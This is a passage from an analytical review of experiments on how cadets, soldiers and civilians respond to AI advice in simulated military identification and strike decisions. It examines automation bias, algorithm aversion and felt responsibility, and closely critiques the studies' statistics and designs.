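A stricter analysis in the appendix covers only switches from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. Among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of these switches that helped rose from around 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. This is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps people use advice well. But the analysis leaves out everyone who kept their first answer, so it cannot show whether they were right to keep it.

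The fall at the top of the curve is also less certain than it looks. Ignoring the other variables, the equation behind it is:

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289 × (AI background) − 1.547 × (AI background)²

The 16% corresponds to a score of 1, but the highest score in the summary table is 0.86. At that score, the equation gives about 19%, close to the rate for people with no AI background. Three-quarters of people scored below about 0.31, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

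Kahn and colleagues suggest that cadets are further along this curve than the public, and so closer to good calibration. The cadets' average score was 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the young members of the public. However, the curve's equation peaks at 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, so the average cadet should be among the people most likely to switch. The unadjusted data peak at around 0.2, which would put the cadets on the downward slope. The researchers also weighted the parts of the index differently in the two studies, so the scores are only roughly comparable. The curve is at best weak support for the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets.

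In the adjusted analysis of the West Point data, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, so the data add no support for the idea that AI lessons were the main reason for the cadets' success. A linear estimate could miss a nonlinear relationship, but we might still expect it to show some effect if that idea were right.

### Was it the training?

Kahn and colleagues think that military and AI education probably made cadets less prone to automation bias. West Point teaches all cadets about working with AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". The researchers say they cannot prove training was the cause, but they conclude that the results suggest training can reduce such biases. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), overstates the result, since every cadet had received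 West Point's education and there were no untrained cadets to compare them with.

I think the most plausible rival explanation is that the cadets were better at recognizing aircraft. The public scored 52% in practice, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, although they had no time limit and learned the answer after each picture. Either they found the task very hard or many of them were not trying. Switching to a teammate's answer is hardly a bias in someone who is guessing, because she has no good reason to prefer her own, whereas a cadet who can see that the tail belongs to an enemy aircraft has a very good reason to keep his answer.

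The researchers respond that they controlled for practice scores and the cadets still did better. But a five-picture practice test measures skill poorly. In the nine-country survey, the average score was 2.65 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 1.21. If everyone had been equally skilled, luck would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.12. This suggests that around four-fifths of the variation in scores came from luck, so controlling for them removes only part of the effect of skill.

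Skill could explain the entire gap between the 23% and 14% overall switching rates. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who got every practice picture right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with just over 25% for those who got none right. At that rate, the cadets' lead of 25 percentage points in practice accuracy would reduce switching by only about two points. But if luck makes the effect of skill look five times smaller than it is, the real reduction would be about nine points, enough to account for the gap. This calculation is crude because it assumes that equal gains in skill reduce switching equally.

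The adjusted analysis also mixes two effects of skill. Skilled people are more likely to start with the right answer, which gives wrong advice more chances to mislead them, but they are also more likely to resist it. These opposing effects may be why practice scores made almost no difference. Looking only at trials with a right first answer would remove the first effect.

The three-year gap between the surveys matters too. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognizing aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much since 2022. The first point is fair, but the experiment also tests how people treat advice from AI. By 2025, many students had seen a chatbot present a wrong answer as fact, whether or not they attended a military academy. The researchers accept that greater exposure to AI since 2022 explains some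 of the cadets' higher scores for AI background. Repeating the public survey now would show how much the gap matters.

The cadets and the public sample also differ in nationality, which the adjusted analysis does not control for. The cadets attend an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Comparing the cadets only with young Americans would be fairer, although the data may include fewer than 100 of them.

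Selection could have affected the results. West Point chooses its students carefully, and people who choose a military career may have been harder to sway before they arrived. The cadets who finished the survey may also have been more diligent or more interested in AI than the 55% who did not. Recruiting through a compulsory course helped the researchers reach cadets in every field of study, but cadets could still choose not to respond. The course credit was probably too small to matter much, but the invitation came from their course director, so cadets may have taken the task more seriously than members of an online survey panel.

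None of this rules out an effect of training. The simplest way to check would be to give the lessons to a random half of new cadets and then test everyone. Researchers could also vary what they teach. If practice at recognizing aircraft works as well as lessons about AI, armed forces should make sure that the software's users can still do the task without it.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors, and they recommend changes to design and procedures as well as training. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Even if the training did help the cadets, the result may not apply to officers who left the academy before it offered that training.

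### When nobody can check the advice

With the easier aircraft pictures, participants could check whether the AI was wrong, but officers may have to decide with much less information. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested civilians under these harder conditions. The first experiment had 135 university students, and the second had 423 American adults who took part online.

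The researchers first showed participants pictures of children and of the destruction caused by a drone strike, to make them take the task seriously. Participants then saw eight aerial photographs in succession, each for about two-thirds of a second. A symbol on each photograph marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians and say how confident they were. A robot gave its answer, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

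The robot could not identify anything. It disagreed with participants half the time, regardless of whether they were right. When it disagreed, the students changed their identification in 58.3% of cases and the online group in 67.3%. In those trials, the students' accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% and the online group's from 65.0% to 41.3%. The researchers summarize these drops, of 18.3 and 23.7 percentage points, by saying that random advice reduced accuracy by about 20%.

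The drops are only for trials in which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people almost always kept their answers, so accuracy hardly changed. Across all trials, random advice lowered the students' accuracy by about 9 points and the online group's by about 12.

A human-like appearance made little difference. The students reacted much the same to a life-sized robot in the room as to one on a screen. In the online experiment, people reversed their answers 67.9% of the time with a talking humanoid and 65.1% with a plain machine that showed its opinion in a text box. A label on a map may therefore sway an officer nearly as easily as a talking assistant would.

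Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust because the robot was useless and had told participants that it could make mistakes. But participants had no good way to discover how useless it was, because they never learned whether they had been right and couldn't check the symbol once it had disappeared. A participant who was right 70% of the time would disagree with a 90% accurate partner in about four of the 12 trials. This robot disagreed in six, too small a difference for most people to notice.

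Participants also mostly deferred when they were unsure. The students who changed their answers had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. It was sensible to follow the robot given that belief, but the belief was wrong and rested on almost no evidence. This is a serious problem, but not automation bias in the strict sense, because the evidence in front of them did not show that the robot was wrong.

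In both experiments, people were less willing to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies. This is mildly reassuring because they were somewhat harder to persuade to strike than to hold back, although the strikes were only simulated.

The experiments did not test soldiers, and the researchers say the task does not resemble real military targeting. They recommend repeating the work with military personnel and suggest making people think before they see the AI's advice. But participants had already given a first answer, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. A longer pause might help more, but not if the evidence is no longer available.

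These civilians can't safely be compared with the cadets. The cadets abandoned a right answer in perhaps 10% of cases, but they could still check the aircraft's features. If they did better because they were good at recognizing aircraft, they might lose that advantage when they had no features to check.

The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* gives fear of blame as a reason for commanders to defer to AI. Neither study reproduced that fear, because the cadets did not risk their careers by overruling the algorithm.

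Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder pictures in the West Point experiment from their count of errors because one feature was completely hidden. This was right for measuring automation bias, but the pictures could also give early evidence of how future officers behave when they cannot check the advice. The researchers could compare how often cadets deferred on these pictures and on the easier ones. If cadets deferred much more when a feature was hidden, their resistance to wrong advice would depend on having a clear view of the target.

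## Do soldiers approve strikes more readily when a machine recommends them?

In *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross tested how machine advice affects decisions to authorize simulated strikes. They ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close replica of an AI decision support system built for military targeting.

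### Human analysts against the machine

*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a planned study in which participants would judge intelligence about a target that came either from AI or from human analysts. The researchers did not predict which source personnel would favor. They wrote that personnel might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or might prefer human analysts because they worry about AI's limits and about who would answer for its mistakes.

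Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when human intelligence officers supplied the information than when an AI system did. The gap was especially large for strikes involving high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property.

The researchers call this "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", and Shereshevsky adds that they found no evidence of automation bias. He argues that legal and ethical scholars so often assume people will rubber-stamp AI targets that the idea risks becoming conventional wisdom, although few have tested it. He also cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

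Soldiers approved fewer strikes when a computer recommended them, which counts against one version of the fear, that soldiers give special authority to a computer's output. It is harder to say whether they were wrong to hold back, or whether they would have noticed a bad recommendation.

Participants may also have been more careful in the survey than they would be at work. A reader commenting on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post about the study on the blog Schneier on Security, raised this possibility and cited reports that operators in Gaza approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds. Participants who read that an AI had recommended a strike could guess what the researchers were interested in. A wish to look responsible would lower approval most where many civilians were at risk, which is the pattern the researchers found.

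### Why civilian harm could widen the gap

Shereshevsky's explanation is that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. But a participant could produce the same pattern without becoming more suspicious of the machine as the stakes rose.

Suppose she believes that human analysts identify a target correctly 90% of the time and the system 80% of the time. Suppose also that she gives a strike on a real target a value of 100 and a strike on a wrong one a value of zero, and subtracts the expected civilian harm. She approves the strike if:

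(probability that the target is real) × 100 > expected civilian harm

If she puts the harm at 20, she approves both strikes, because 90 and 80 are both well above it. If she puts it at 85, she approves only the one that human analysts recommended. Her opinion of the system is the same in both cases, but it changes her decision only when the choice is close. No officer would put numbers on civilian lives this way, but the same reasoning applies to anyone who demands more certainty before approving a more harmful strike.

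Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes two reasons for refusing an algorithm's advice: believing that it is less able than a person, and disliking having to choose an algorithm at all. The participant in the example has only the first reason. She would make the same choices if she instead thought both sources were 90% accurate but subtracted 10 points for having to act on a machine's recommendation. Either reason could therefore explain the larger gap at high collateral damage.

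Of the two, only the dislike would point to principled resistance, because good test results could change a belief about ability.

### What more information changed

The second experiment provides some evidence about which reason was at work. Another reader on Schneier on Security, citing the paper's figures, says that both experiments compared AI with human analysts and that the scenarios in the second included three points of source data. In their abstract, the researchers call such additions "explainable AI" features, which show a user some of the basis for a recommendation.

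With this information, participants no longer clearly preferred the human source. Shereshevsky writes that the extra detail "eliminated" the gap, while the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* claims only that explanations reduced aversion. The weaker claim is safer, because an experiment can fail to detect a gap that still exists.

The study's size gives a rough idea of how large such a gap could be. If the participants were split evenly between the two experiments and then between the two sources, each group had about 500 people. If each person judged one strike, the margin of error would be about six percentage points for the difference between two approval rates, and about nine points for the change in that difference from one experiment to the other. A drop in the difference from eight points to zero could then be due to chance. If each person judged several strikes, the margins would be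 narrower.

Participants also weren't randomly assigned between experiments, only within each one, so any differences in who took part, or at what stage of the war, could have changed the gap too. It would be better to give the source data to a random half of participants in the same experiment.

If the explanation did close the gap, beliefs about the machine's ability explain the result better than simple dislike of machines does. Someone who objects to acting on a machine's recommendation should still object after seeing its sources. But the extra data may also have made participants feel that they were making the decision and the machine was only supplying information, since someone who reads three pieces of intelligence can judge the target herself. That could satisfy an officer who objects on principle to handing over decisions.

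A smaller gap between approval of human-recommended and machine-recommended strikes does not necessarily mean more trust in the machine. Approval of machine-recommended strikes could have risen, or approval of human-recommended ones could have fallen because participants saw how thin the intelligence was. If explanations made people more careful with both sources, that would reassure anyone worried about rubber-stamping, but a rise only in approval of the machine's strikes would be harder to judge.

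The researchers say that explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations". To show that, they would need to vary the quality of the evidence as well as its quantity. For example, half of the machine's recommendations could come with data that supported the choice of target, and half with data that undermined it, such as a record showing that a phone had changed hands a week earlier. Thoughtful participants should approve more of the well-supported strikes and fewer of the others. If approval rose for both, the explanations would have made the advice more persuasive without making people better at judging it.

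### Vengefulness, politics and technical knowledge

On Schneier on Security, the same reader summarized the paper's tables and listed three traits associated with approving more strikes: feeling vengeful toward the adversary, being male and holding conservative political views. Technological literacy was associated with how sure participants felt about their decisions.

These are correlations, because researchers can't randomly assign people to feel vengeful. They also concern approval of strikes in general. If vengeful participants approved more strikes whether a human or a machine recommended them, that would reflect their attitude to the enemy, not their trust in AI. To test for a link with trust in AI, we would need to check whether the gap in approval between human and machine recommendations was smaller among vengeful participants than among the rest.

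In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments with 605 to 1,345 participants each. Participants did not generally defer to an algorithm, and overrode it when other evidence contradicted it. But they followed its advice selectively, when it matched ethnic stereotypes. If soldiers behave similarly, those who already want to strike may accept a machine's recommendation with little thought, while others reject it. The average could then show aversion to the machine's advice even though some of the people most eager to strike were checking it least.

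The link between technological literacy and certainty is also ambiguous. People who understand the technology may be more certain because they make better decisions, or because familiarity makes them overconfident. Certainty is useful to an officer only if she is more often right when she feels certain, and testing that requires strike decisions with a known right answer.

### When is a refusal a mistake?

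Refusing a machine's advice counts as algorithm aversion only if the advice was sound. A 2019 study by Logg and colleagues, quoted in *Algorithm aversion* on Jason Collins's blog, could check this because the forecasts could be scored against actual outcomes. It found that experienced professional forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and that this made them less accurate.

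Shandler and colleagues mainly report comparisons between sources, levels of collateral damage and amounts of information. Telling aversion to the machine from good judgment would require comparing responses to right and wrong recommendations. Suppose, for example, that human analysts and a machine each recommend 100 strikes, 60 of them sound, and that participants approve 70 of the human-recommended strikes and 60 of the machine-recommended ones.

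| | Human source | Machine source, if aversion | Machine source, if better scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound strikes approved (of 60) | 54 | 44 | 54 |
| Unsound strikes approved (of 40) | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| All strikes approved (of 100) | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 78 | 68 | 88 |

Participants approved 60% of the machine's recommendations in both cases. In the aversion case, they rejected ten good strikes because a machine had recommended them. In the scrutiny case, the word "AI" made them check more carefully, and they rejected ten bad strikes that they would have accepted from a colleague.

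Suppose an explanation raises approval of the machine's strikes from 60 to 70, closing the gap. Right decisions rise from 68 to 78 if it restores approval of the ten good strikes in the aversion case, but fall from 88 to 78 if it leads people to accept ten more bad strikes in the scrutiny case. A researcher who saw only approval rates would count the explanation as equally successful in both cases.

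The example also shows that automation bias can be present even when approval is lower. In the aversion case, participants still approved 16 of the machine's 40 unsound strikes. If the evidence on the screen showed what was wrong with those strikes, all 16 approvals were errors of commission. A group can reject too much of a machine's good advice and also accept too much of its bad advice. Kahn and colleagues could look for both errors at West Point because they knew the right answers.

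The Israeli results are good evidence against automation bias in this setting if the term means deferring to a machine more than to a person. If it means following a machine despite evidence that it is wrong, researchers can detect it only by giving participants a wrong recommendation and enough evidence to see the fault. Participants could also prefer human analysts and still rubber-stamp recommendations from both sources. If they approved 95% of human-recommended strikes and 88% of machine-recommended ones, the lower rate for the machine would count as aversion, although they would be checking very little.

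Shereshevsky's own legal work gives another reason to doubt that these refusals are errors. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces often hold back for moral, practical or operational reasons. An officer can therefore reasonably decline to bomb a building even when the machine correctly identifies a man inside as an enemy fighter.

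The law is also least precise about high-damage strikes, where the experiment found the largest gap. It prohibits civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, but gives commanders broad discretion to decide what is excessive, so two careful officers could disagree about such a strike without either being wrong.

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany have considered stricter rules for strikes that AI systems help to plan. One rule would presume such a strike illegal if civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Another would allow it only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges serious difficulties, including how to define a high-value target. Still, participants who were more reluctant to approve the most harmful strikes a machine recommended acted roughly as such rules would require, so it seems odd to treat their caution as a bias.

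### Australian cadets who ignored the labels

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remotely controlled weapon, and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. A stranger appeared in each clip, and the trainee could click to shoot or let the clip run. The choices had clear right answers, which strike approvals usually lack.

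The orders allowed fire only after "positive identification" of hostile intent. A stranger who aimed a rifle met that standard, but one with a camera or a phone did not. Some clips had no labels, and others had boxes and captions like those object-recognition software produces. Some of the captions were wrong, and the researchers had warned the trainees that this could happen.

Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on what they saw and gave the labels little weight, perhaps because of the warning. This is more direct evidence against automation bias than the Israeli result, since some of the labels were wrong and the trainees could see the stranger.

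However, the trainees' own eyes did not serve them very well. The researchers' statistical model of the first series of clips appears to be a standard logit, which estimates the log-odds of a right decision. On that assumption, the published estimates for the higher-resolution clips give:

stranger with a rifle: 0.84 + 1.72 = 2.56, or about 93% right

stranger with a camera: 0.84 − 1.72 = −0.88, or about 29% right

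Trainees shot the person with the camera roughly seven times in ten, and correct labels made no detectable difference. If trainees mistook the camera for a gun, ignoring a correct label was serious under-reliance. But they could have recognized the camera and still judged the person hostile, in which case a label naming the object would not have helped. In the second series, trainees were right about 95% of the time, so labels could have improved their accuracy only slightly.

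The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. For the higher-resolution clips in the first series, the estimated effect of correct labels was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.21. The true effect could plausibly be as large as 0.4 in either direction, which is about ten percentage points for a trainee who would otherwise be right half the time.

The two studies may have found different results because the source of advice matters less when people have other evidence. The Australians could watch the stranger, and the labels made no clear difference. The Israelis had to rely on someone else's intelligence, and they cared whether a person or a machine had produced it until they saw more of the underlying data. This is only a hypothesis, because the studies also differed in nationality, task and training. A researcher could test it by showing the same participants the same target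 with and without video.

### From military personnel to officers

Shandler and colleagues describe their participants as military personnel, a term that covers conscripts, sergeants and reservists as well as officers. Their overall result is therefore an average across a broader group than the people who authorize strikes. According to the legal magazine JUSTICE, only a commander in the Israeli army can make the final decision to use force, so a corporal who approves a strike in an experiment is imagining a responsibility she would not have in her job.

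Officers might be more averse to machine advice than the average participant because they would have to answer for the result, or they might equally be less averse because they have seen human intelligence fail. Separate results for officers would help only if there were enough of them. If one participant in ten was an officer, each experiment would have had only about 50 officers per source, and the margin of error for the gap between sources would be about 20 percentage points. In that case, the study would be weak evidence about the officers who order strikes, though still good evidence about soldiers in general.

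Even if officers share this reluctance, they could still approve far more strikes because AI can recommend many more targets. Shereshevsky compares a hypothetical human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 70% of the human-recommended targets and 60% of the machine's, they would authorize 70 strikes a year in the first case and 10,950 in the second. To keep the number at 70, they would have to reject more than 99.6% of the machine's recommendations.

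## Does machine advice change moral choices and the sense of responsibility?

An officer considering a strike has to judge facts, such as whether a man is carrying a weapon, and values, such as how much danger to civilians the target justifies. Software can advise on both. At Belgium's Royal Military Academy in Brussels, Adriana Salatino, Arthur Prével, Emilie Caspar and Salvatore Lo Bue have studied how its advice affects value judgments. Their participants play drone operators who decide whether to attack, with or without a machine's help. The researchers also ask participants how responsible they feel for their decisions. This bears on some officers' worry that nobody will be accountable when AI is involved.

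### Allies on a radar screen

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, gave 31 cadets a simulated radar display showing 100 groups of ten allied soldiers and, in most trials, one enemy. If a cadet left the enemy alone, five allies would die. If he attacked, he might kill allies nearby. In the difficult trials, 10, 20 or 30 allies were at risk, with a probability of death between 10% and 50% that depended on their distance from the enemy. Attacking led to fewer expected deaths if:

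(allies at risk) × (probability of death) < 5

With 20 allies at a 20% risk, the expected loss is four, so attacking is better. At 40%, the expected loss is eight, so holding fire is better.

Each cadet completed three blocks of 45 trials. A third of the trials were difficult, a third had an enemy with no allies close by, and a third had no enemy. In every block, cadets could mark the danger area around the enemy. One block added a colored scale that showed the risk to allies, and another added a yes-or-no recommendation, which favored the choice with fewer expected deaths.

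| Machine's help | Choices with fewest expected deaths | Felt responsibility (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Danger area only | 94.1% | 84 |
| Danger area and risk scale | 92.6% | 72 |
| Danger area and recommendation | 95.8% | 59 |

Cadets made significantly better choices with the recommendation than with the risk scale, but the difference between the recommendation and the danger area alone was not significant (p = 0.089). The percentages include the easy trials, in which cadets were right about 99% of the time. If the recommendation helped only in the difficult trials, the gain there over the danger area alone would be about five percentage points.

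Salatino and colleagues expected cadets to attack more often as the machine did more, but found no significant change. Their design was unlikely to produce one, even if cadets followed the machine closely. By the formula above, attacking was better in seven of the 15 difficult trials, worse in seven and equal in one. A cadet who obeyed every recommendation would have attacked about half the time, close to the 54% of difficult trials in which the cadets attacked overall.

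The experiment also could not detect automation bias. Cadets who followed the recommendation saved allied lives, so it was never wrong by the researchers' own standard.

### Two ways to measure responsibility

At the end of each block, cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely). The average fell by 25 points between the block with the least help and the block with recommendations, to 59. That is still well toward the responsible end of the scale, so the cadets felt that they shared the decision with the machine, not that the machine had made it.

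Felt responsibility also fell, by 12 points, when the machine showed the risk to allies but made no recommendation. On this measure, information alone weakened the sense of responsibility, although designers sometimes leave the conclusion to the user in the hope of keeping people fully in charge.

People asked directly how much control they felt may give the answer that seems expected, so the researchers added an indirect measure. A cadet heard a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds after confirming his choice, then estimated the delay. People tend to perceive a shorter delay between an action and its result when they acted voluntarily, an effect called intentional binding. The researchers subtracted each estimate from 500, the average true delay, so a higher score indicates a stronger feeling of control.

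The machine's help made no detectable difference to this score. Cadets gave longer estimates in the difficult trials, about 381 milliseconds compared with 353 when an enemy was present and no allies were at risk. This could mean that they felt less in control when lives were at stake on both sides, but the difficult trials may also have had more long delays, because the software did not balance the three delays across types of trial. This flaw does not affect the comparison between levels of help, because each block included every delay 15 times.

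The two measures may diverge because pressing a key can feel just as voluntary after a recommendation, even if a cadet who thinks about it afterwards reasonably gives the machine some of the credit or blame. Wording also affects such judgments. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) describes an experiment by Petersen and Almor on AI that causes harm. People assigned responsibility differently when they read that "Dr. AI advised" something than when they read that someone had used an AI system to advise. The difference was larger among people with less experience of such systems.

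### An aggressive adviser and a cautious one

In the same team's *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), published in *Scientific Reports*, cadets again played drone operators and decided whether to attack, based on the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They completed one block without AI, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI. This design was better suited to revealing influence on attacks than the radar experiment, because an adviser that consistently leans one way can change the overall attack rate, whereas the radar experiment's balanced recommendations could not.

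The AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult situations. Whoever sets how cautious such a system's advice is may therefore affect how often its operators attack, even though the operators make every decision. A commander who wanted fewer civilian deaths could choose a cautious setting, but a supplier could also change the setting in a software update without the operators noticing.

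This influence could improve cadets' decisions if an aggressive adviser led them to make justified attacks or a cautious one led them to cancel unjustified ones. Researchers would need an independent standard, such as the judgment of experienced officers, to tell whether either adviser made decisions better or worse.

Cadets felt less responsible with either adviser. If they were using the machine mainly to escape guilt for killing, the aggressive adviser should have had the larger effect, although holding fire can also lead to deaths. The drop with the cautious adviser suggests that people feel less responsible when they have an adviser, whatever it recommends.

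Participants' sense of control, measured indirectly, was higher in the morally difficult situations, the opposite of the result in the radar experiment. The timing flaw in that earlier experiment may explain the difference. Salatino and colleagues also thought the radar display had been too abstract to make cadets imagine the people at risk.

The team had reasoned that cadets who felt less responsible would attack more readily. The radar experiment did not support this idea, because the cadets' sense of responsibility fell sharply but their attack rate did not change significantly. A better test would check whether the cadets whose sense of responsibility falls most also change their decisions most. If they don't, the loss of responsibility would not explain why officers follow the machine, though it may still matter, for example because officers who feel less responsible learn less from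 their mistakes.

### Four seconds to decide

Military users often have little time, and people in a hurry may rely more on a machine. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), a conference chapter, reports a test of this with 36 cadets and officers. Participants read about the enemy forces in a scenario and the risks to allies, civilians and infrastructure, and had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide. In half the blocks, an AI gave a recommendation after they had reviewed the scenario but before their final decision. After deciding, participants saw a picture of the outcome and rated their responsibility.

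Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong and 60% of the morally difficult ones. The type of scenario was the only factor that Salatino and colleagues report as affecting attacks. The AI and the time limit slightly affected how participants felt. On a 200-point scale, their sense of responsibility averaged 75 without AI and 69 with it, and 73 when they had 15 seconds to decide and 71 when they had 4.

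The researchers say that the lower sense of responsibility under time pressure supports the idea that haste may lead to over-reliance. This is weak support, because someone can feel less responsible for a hurried decision without having followed the machine more closely.

In the preprint *Split-Second Decisions*, cadets and officers played drone operators under high and low time pressure, with advice from an AI that sometimes made obviously wrong suggestions. Participants were more likely to make these wrong choices when the AI recommended them. Time pressure did not increase the effect.

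The comparison with unaided decisions accounts for mistakes participants would have made anyway. If participants could see that the suggestions were wrong, as the researchers intended, the result is automation bias in the strict sense, and it occurred in a group that included officers.

### Do the two reports agree?

In the chapter, AI made no reported difference to the attack rate, whereas in the preprint it led people into wrong decisions. These findings can both be true, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average over all recommendations. Suppose participants attack in 60% of difficult scenarios when they decide alone. With AI, they attack in 70% of the scenarios where it recommends attacking and 50% of those where it recommends holding fire. If the AI gives each recommendation equally often, the overall attack rate is still 60%, although the advice has changed many decisions.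 Researchers can detect this only by analysing the two kinds of recommendation separately.

In both reports, time pressure had no detectable effect on decisions, but they differ slightly on responsibility. The chapter reports that participants felt less responsible under the shorter time limit overall, and particularly in the morally difficult scenarios. The preprint reports this drop mainly when participants worked with the AI, especially under high time pressure. It adds that participants seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI was wrong, which suggests that some of them noticed its mistakes.

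The two reports should probably not count as independent confirmation of each other. Their designs are so similar that they may share some or all of their participants.

The lack of a time effect is also only weak evidence that haste is harmless. Based on the published statistics, the chapter's analysis of attacks appears to have used only about 28 of the 36 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect. The shorter limit of four seconds may also have hurried people only in the hardest cases. In the radar experiment, where cadets had 15 seconds, they took an average of 4.6 seconds over the difficult decisions and less than three over the easy ones. This comparison is rough because the later scenarios contained more information.

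Salatino and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Tatasciore and Loft in which time pressure did harm performance. Participants accepted or rejected a machine's advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission, and they caught fewer of the machine's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. To judge how much pressure a time limit creates, researchers also need to know how long the advice takes to check. Twelve seconds can be very short for comparing several vehicles but ample if a glance is enough.

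### How hard were the hard cases?

The supplement to *Split-Second Decisions* describes how officers helped choose the scenarios. Five officers assessed 128 situations and identified 30 as clear and 55 as morally demanding. Five others then said whether they would attack in each of the 55. The researchers kept 15 in which at least one of these officers would attack. They took the overall attack rate of 20% as a sign of hesitation.

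If the 20% refers to the 15 chosen scenarios, exactly one expert officer in five would have attacked in each, because a scenario was included only if at least one would attack. Four in five would then have held fire every time, which looks more like broad agreement than a dilemma. Participants in the conference chapter attacked in 60% of their difficult scenarios, three times the experts' rate if the scenarios were the same. However, the 20% may cover all 55 scenarios, in which case the experts could have been much more willing to attack in the 15 that the researchers kept.

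The experts' answers matter for judging the AI's influence, because advice to hold fire would have moved participants toward the experts' view only if most experts opposed attacking. Publishing those answers for each scenario would provide the independent standard that research on moral advice usually lacks.

### Opposite advice from a familiar teammate

The Belgian participants first met their AI adviser in the laboratory, but the 62 US cadets in a study by Tossell and colleagues had worked with their teammates for three months in a course on military strategy. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets a talking robot with a humanlike face and the other 21 a human. Both kinds of teammate gathered intelligence, checked targets and analyzed threats in a simulated command center.

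The imaginary war that followed had five options, ranging from one in which all the soldiers would die and all the civilians would live (about 6 million deaths) to the reverse (about 4 million). The first recommendation, to minimize total deaths, therefore favored sacrificing the civilians, and the second favored sacrificing the soldiers, but neither contained any new facts.

After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot (49%) and 10 of the 21 with a human (48%) changed their answer. After the second, 18 of those 20 and all 10 of those with a human changed again. Israeli personnel, by contrast, approved strikes less readily when the recommendation came from a machine. But the cadet groups were so small that the margin of error for the difference between them is about 26 percentage points, so the robot could have been considerably less or more persuasive than the human.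 Tossell and colleagues planned to test whether the two were equivalent, counting a difference of up to 0.75 points on the five-point scale as negligible, but they present only ordinary tests, which found no significant difference.

A more serious problem is that no cadets answered the question again without advice. Some people change their answer when asked to reconsider, so the advice may not have caused all 30 changes. It probably caused many of them, because nearly all the first changes were toward the recommendation, and all 34 cadets who changed their answers after the second recommendation chose fewer civilian deaths.

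The direction of the changes does not show that the adviser mattered. A printed note identifying the option with the fewest deaths might have had the same effect. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking one group to reconsider without any prompt and giving another the note.

Another limitation is that every cadet heard the argument for fewer total deaths first and the argument for protecting civilians second. The cadets had leaned toward protecting civilians at the start, so the second recommendation may have worked because it came last or because it matched what they already believed. After both recommendations, 19 cadets were more protective of civilians than they had been before any advice, and only one was less so. If the second recommendation worked only because it came last, reversing the order should leave cadets more willing to sacrifice civilians than they were at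 first.

The cadets' comments show that stated trust can be a poor guide to influence. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and several others questioned whether a machine could understand morality. No more than 8% of explanations at either stage described simply following the adviser. Yet cadets advised by the robot changed their answers about as often as those advised by a human. Some may have accepted the argument while rejecting its source, and others may have misunderstood the options. One cadet praised his new choice for minimizing deaths "while also placing the burden on the warfighters", although the option with the fewest deaths killed only civilians.

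### Labels that made no detectable difference

In the Australian experiment that Dobos and colleagues described, trainee officers watched videos of a stranger and decided whether to shoot, and AI labels made no significant difference. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54 trainees first saw clear videos. The researchers suspected that the labels were irrelevant because everyone could see what the stranger was holding, so they darkened and blurred the videos and showed them to 27 other trainees.

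The task became harder, as the share of right decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

| Label | Right decisions, clear videos | Right decisions, blurred videos |
|---|---|---|
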